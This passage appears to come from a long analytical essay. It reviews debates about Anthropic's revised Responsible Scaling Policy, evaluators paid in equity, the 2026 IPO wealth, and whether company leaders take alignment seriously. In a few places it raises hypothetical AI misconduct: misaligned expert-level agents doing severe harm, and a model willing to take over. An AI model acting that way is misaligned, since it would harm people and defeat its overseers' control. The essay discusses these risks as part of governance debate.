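Some readers felt betrayed. One commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. When the commenter asked about the supposed promise not to push the frontier, employees would answer that, whatever vague things anyone had said about the frontier, the RSP was an explicit commitment and people should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The commenter quoted Hubinger as an example. Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining what the policy required, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a different question. The commenter compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids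 sharing private messages, then changes the policy and shares them.

The comparison is fair to the people who relied on those assurances, but Karnofsky partly answered it by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, but guessed there was some truth in the complaint. He also accepted that the policy easily gave the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

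METR's original proposal included a more candid way out, an escape clause for a company whose rivals raced ahead. A company using it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy before any model required a pause, so it never had to make that admission. Karnofsky expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers to scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient, but they could learn much the same from the revision.

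Scholl was right that the RSP would not stop Anthropic when stopping was expensive. Karnofsky doesn't believe that a policy like this will make any leading AI company slow down much on its own. He also agrees with Scholl that present tests often can't show how dangerous a model is. But Scholl blamed the policy's vagueness, whereas Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in 2026 because it was too definite. If the commitment had been as vague as he thought, the company could have kept it. The weakness was that Anthropic could release itself from the commitment. A commenter who said they had no authority to speak for the company saw some chance that it would one day pause alone, but only because its leaders already thought this wise. Such a pause would be evidence about their judgement, and would not show that the policy had bound them.

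Scholl had also said that a company that can't keep the risk low should say so loudly. Karnofsky partly does this when he agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies". But he was giving his own views, and one reader objected that such an important sentence was buried two-thirds of the way through a long post.

### Rules the company can't rewrite

A law is the obvious remedy if a company can drop its own rules. Scholl and Hatfield-Dodds had argued about this in 2025, after another critic, Samin, accused Anthropic in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* of lobbying against mandatory RSPs. Samin said he couldn't describe the meeting where this had happened without exposing his source, and told readers to ask Jack Clark, the co-founder who speaks for Anthropic on policy.

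Hatfield-Dodds, who preferred general frameworks to detailed rules, was willing to require every developer to have something like an RSP. But he wrote that locking the ideas of 2023 into law would have been a serious mistake. Scholl asked when the right time would be, given that Amodei expected ASL-4 systems between 2025 and 2028. Scholl also doubted that laws modelled on the RSP would help. Hatfield-Dodds replied that it made little sense to discuss when to legislate without discussing what the law would require, and that he would support more specific rules once the science was good enough.

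Version 3 gives each of them some support. Anthropic now regards important parts of its 2023 policy as design flaws, so a law that copied them would probably look flawed now. But waiting for better science left the company free to drop its promise. Hubinger has said that the case for RSPs always depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

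California's SB 53 makes developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, as a commenter under Karnofsky's post pointed out. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. The commenter added that Anthropic was the first company to change its framework so that following it no longer meant keeping such commitments. SB 53 is the kind of law Hatfield-Dodds preferred, and it holds a company only to what that company chooses to write. The same commenter pointed to a European code of practice, under which companies agree to proceed only if they themselves determine that the risks are acceptable.

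## Can the people who judge the danger be trusted to do so?

Since Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, much depends on the people who apply it. In his September 2024 post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Scholl wrote that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive much of their pay as equity (company shares, or options to buy them). The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger stands to lose huge sums by doing so. Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash instead.

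When a reader asked whom he meant, Scholl named company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers. At Anthropic, the leaders matter most, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough.

Another critic of the company argued that incentives bias people more when the evidence is more open to interpretation. Anthropic was in that position in 2025, when it could not show that its latest model was either safe or dangerous. The same critic thought a pause lasting months or years could destroy the company and make its employees' shares worthless.

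### Whether cash would help

Ryan Greenblatt had suggested something similar to various people, and he relayed the strongest objection he knew. Colleagues may be more willing to believe an employee who calls for a halt if that employee owns shares and stands to lose money from the halt. Evaluators employed on the same terms as everyone else are also part of the team. If the company sets them apart, engineers may see them as members of a rival "AI safety" tribe and resist a decision that costs everyone money.

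aysja thought this was backwards. An evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then act on the estimate, ideally in ways it has set out beforehand. If the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, or how much the warning cost them, the company's way of managing risk is already broken. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect to live in a world where it wasn't broken. The later history of the RSP supports him, since Anthropic has moved away from fixed responses. Even so, he came down on the side of cash, given what he knew of the actual companies.

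The objection also leaves out the fact that shares make evaluators less likely to give a warning in the first place, even if they may make the warning more believable. A commenter in a later discussion thought the extra credibility would work only inside the company, where a worried employee can tell colleagues that a halt would hurt everyone's shares, including the employee's own. Outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and many already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they would be more impressed by an evaluator with no shares.

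One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000–900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of a thousand such employees with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. Others pointed out that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. If 50 of the thousand did, the cost would be about $30 million a year. One of them thought OpenAI could almost certainly raise even the full $600 million, despite reportedly losing $5 billion a year.

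The commenter who had supplied the figures accepted this but said the company would have to define who counts as an evaluator and how much say other employees have, and that people would find it harder to move in and out of the role. This seems a real nuisance, though a company that can't say who is responsible for judging its models has a more serious problem than complicated pay arrangements.

### People who took the shares

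Joe Carlsmith had led a team studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and its constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. It seemed to Scholl like a basic precaution that people in such jobs not stand to lose huge sums if their own evaluations suggested that further training or deployment was unsafe.

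Carlsmith answered that the conflict was real. Equity could bias his assessment of a model, and even if he assessed the model correctly, it could give him a financial reason to prefer something worse for the world. But he wouldn't casually turn down that much money. He could donate much of it, and he also cared about his own security and freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children. He planned to accept the shares for now, manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, and give them up later if he came to think he should.

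Carlsmith was also unsure what general rule would be best. A company could pay its safety staff the same total in cash. If it doesn't, and safety staff feel obliged to refuse their shares, safety work becomes much worse paid than capabilities work. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money might then choose capabilities. This is a good argument against relying on individual sacrifice, but it doesn't count against Scholl's proposal, because he wanted the companies to change how they pay people. Carlsmith's own plan is weak in that it relies on a man with a stake in the company to judge whether the stake is affecting his judgement.

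Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought equity hardly affected their decisions. They had pledged half of it to charity and couldn't remember ever thinking about its value when arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. They thought friends and colleagues distort a person's thinking far more, and that just choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably matters ten times as much. A commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to take their word for it. Another commenter thought the point about colleagues might well be true, but saw it as a reason to both refuse the equity and plan how to resist the social pressure.

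Scholl had a similar exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky explained that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to write about AI risk at a policy institute, partly because his marriage made his role in Open Philanthropy's grants awkward. Scholl found the conflict of interest more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether Karnofsky was trying to convert the Anthropic equity into cash.

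Karnofsky said the decision about the shares was his wife's, and that she had no immediate plan to give them all up. They carried voting rights, so giving them up could affect who controls the company. He also thought doing so would make little difference, since nobody would consider him impartial while he was married to Anthropic's president. He asked people to weigh his arguments on their merits with the conflict of interest in mind. He said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

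That last assurance is less convincing now, because the 2026 policy he led removed Anthropic's promise to pause, which probably made the shares safer to own. His reasons for the change, which he has published at length, may still be right. But under the old policy he felt pressure to conclude that models were below its thresholds, which supports Scholl's general worry. That pressure came from the damage the opposite conclusion would do to the company, so an evaluator paid entirely in cash would feel some of it too.

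In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, which a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky also described how he would decide whether to stop if he ran an AI company. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. He would continue if he had a strong case that it was safe. If the model might be able and willing to take over but nobody could be sure, he would ask what a pause could accomplish politically, and he didn't think he could draw the line in advance. A person's financial interest can most easily influence the decision in this middle case.

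### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, calculated from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion in other forms of equity. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the total at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, which fits the average of over $40 million each that Fore (2026) gave in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. Early hires pull the average up, and at least 400 of them hold $100 million or more. Cameron also cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, so the typical stake is probably nearer $10 million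 than $40 million.

These sums make the conflict of interest far larger than it was when Scholl wrote his post. They also make it hard to persuade evaluators to accept his remedy, because an evaluator who had taken a fixed cash salary instead of early options would have missed one of the largest gains employees of any company have ever made.

On the other hand, the listing removes some practical obstacles. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so it can't claim to be short of cash, and shares with a market price are easy to sell. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). After that, someone in Carlsmith's position could end most of the conflict by selling, without giving up the wealth. The company could require its evaluators to sell on a schedule fixed in advance,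 so that nobody times a sale around a test result.

It is unclear whether the people who judge Anthropic's models are now paid differently from other staff. The company seems not to have adopted Scholl's idea by late 2025, more than a year after his post, since it offered equity to Carlsmith, whose work bears directly on whether Claude is safe.

Cash salaries would do little about the founders' conflict of interest. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a portion Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price, but they would keep about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. The pledge does not remove the conflict, because a founder who expects the money to save many lives has a generous reason to want a high share price, and may find that reason easier to act on than greed. The employee who had pledged half their equity said their colleagues would give to much the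 same causes, so even without any shares, the employee would have almost as strong an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The employee meant this as reassurance about personal equity, but it implies that the conflict extends to anyone who hopes to see those causes funded. Charities are already preparing for the money, and if some of it reaches groups that test or criticise AI companies, those groups will depend on Anthropic's success too.

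### Whether Amodei is acting in good faith

Money can bias honest people, but Scholl also doubts whether Anthropic's chief executive is honest with himself about alignment. This doubt is separate from the charge that he misled investors or supporters. The argument arose in 2025 under a post by Raemon, who had many complaints about Anthropic but had concluded, after years of arguing with its employees, that its leaders were "at least reasonably earnestly trying to do good things within their worldview".

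Scholl replied that this is probably true of most people, including most of those who have done great harm in history. He said that people sometimes act on their beliefs and sometimes form a worldview afterwards to justify what they already wanted to do, and that one can sometimes tell the difference by checking whether the worldview is coherent. Scholl thought nobody could check Amodei's views about alignment this way because, as far as he knew, Amodei had written nothing on the subject apart from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He guessed that Amodei was not privately holding a coherent view and had only the usual human justifications. Scholl thought Amodei's regular remarks about misuse reflected some real thought, but complained that in interviews Amodei almost always changes the subject from alignment to misuse.

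Raemon suggested that Amodei simply doesn't think alignment is that hard. Scholl answered that, if so, Amodei would probably have given his arguments by now. Raemon thought sincerely holding this view fitted Amodei better than being a generic chief executive who follows incentives and makes up the reasons later.

Silence is weak evidence of bad faith, since a chief executive may leave technical arguments to researchers. Coherence isn't a very good test either, because a clever person can construct a coherent excuse and plenty of sincere people hold muddled views. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be that Amodei's stated beliefs had led him to do things he would rather have avoided. His list of choices that lost Anthropic money or favour is evidence of this kind, though he may have had other motives for several of them.

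Greenblatt guessed that the leaders who think actively about misalignment, particularly Amodei and the co-founder Jared Kaplan, rate the risk about a fifth as high as he does and the danger from totalitarian governments about twice as high. If so, they could in good faith think it sensible to stay at the frontier. Greenblatt thought opinionated staff on the alignment science team were closer to his own view.

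At least some employees hold views precise enough to argue with. Raemon wrote that racing would be crazy even if there were only a 15% chance that alignment requires a pause of a decade or more. Zac Hatfield-Dodds agreed that a 15% chance would be enough to matter but put the figure at about 5%. Raemon admitted that at 5% it would be hard to say whether misalignment or misuse was the greater danger, but still suspected that Anthropic's employees had biased reasons for choosing such low numbers, which is again a concern about incentives.

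At least one Anthropic founder, Kaplan, has heard the case that alignment is hard from inside the company, though it isn't clear whether it changed his mind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and it thanks Kaplan, among others, for discussion and comments. The post describes most current models as pretty well aligned, so its warning is mainly about what comes later.

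Scholl has challenged Anthropic's researchers as well as its chief executive. In a reply apparently addressed to Sam Bowman, who works on alignment there, he discussed the risk that Anthropic might unwittingly put misaligned agents, about as capable as human experts, where they could do severe harm. He quoted a claim that planned work could "almost entirely mitigate" this risk even without further breakthroughs, and called it wildly overconfident. Scholl said the post had helped him understand the company's strategy but gave little argument that it would work.

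The claim is narrower than it may sound, because it excludes systems far more capable than human experts and harm that someone causes on purpose. Still, "almost entirely" is a strong claim about methods that nobody has yet tried on the systems in question. Good faith also resolves less of the dispute than either side might hope, because a sincere researcher who overrates a safety plan could approve a dangerous model just as easily as a cynical one.

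### How people would react

In the 2025 thread where Samin accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation, a commenter demanded that critics either produce a numerical model showing that supporting the company was a bad bet or admit they were confused. Scholl thought critics could have other grounds, such as ethical considerations that are hard to quantify. He gave the example of a rule of thumb: before doing something, imagine how people would react if they learned of it. In this case, the act was creating minds vastly smarter than any person, with a double-digit percentage risk of killing everyone on Earth. He guessed that people would respond with "literal worldwide riots", and thought this should usually outweigh somebody's private cost-benefit calculation.

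He had reason to distrust the demand for numbers. In another discussion, a commenter imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. A critic pointed out that these numbers favour Anthropic only if it gets there first and the others then don't build their own. If both companies build it and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%. The risk is then about 40%, which is higher than if only the other company had built it. Anthropic's presence helps in this example only if it stops the others or makes them a good deal safer, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about rivals.

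The test of public reaction has problems too. Nathan Helm-Burger replied that technology leaders had already announced, fairly clearly, that they were spending billions to build such minds at such a risk, and nobody had rioted. Another commenter asked whether Scholl's reasoning would have predicted worldwide riots against the makers of nuclear weapons, which had posed a several per cent risk of extinction. The commenter thought people don't react in proportion to risks of that size.

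A defender of Scholl's side answered that nuclear weapons are different. A country whose enemy has the bomb wants its own to avoid being destroyed, and once both have it, neither wants to use it. The public also learned of the closest calls only much later. With AI, each company has a commercial reason to go further than the last, and every step adds to the danger. These differences explain why someone might accept the bomb and reject the AI race, but they don't justify the prediction of riots, since the warnings about AI are already public. Someone could reply that people haven't absorbed the warnings, but then public calm could never count as evidence against the prediction.

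Knight Lee called Scholl's rule a very good one and bet that even Anthropic would agree with it, but thought the company was in a no-win situation because its rivals would build AGI just as fast without Anthropic. Another commenter doubted that this would calm anyone, because most people would still think it wrong to gamble with their lives at all, even if they heard that Anthropic had added only a little to a risk that others were already imposing. That may well be true, though it is a guess about public opinion too.

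Scholl's rule makes more sense as a test of whether the people bearing the risk would agree to it if they understood it. Riots are probably the wrong thing to look for, because people can object strongly without rioting. Crowds have also rioted over vaccination, so anger alone doesn't show that an act is wrong. Some of Anthropic's staff doubt that a company is entitled to decide for the people bearing the risk. Carlsmith wrote, in the post announcing his new job, that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

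If people would refuse the gamble, Anthropic has a strong reason to state the danger plainly and support laws that let the public decide. Their refusal does much less to answer the original question of whether backing Anthropic is a bad bet when its rivals are racing too. People who objected to the gamble would object to OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the same reason, and their objection wouldn't show whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race or out of it.
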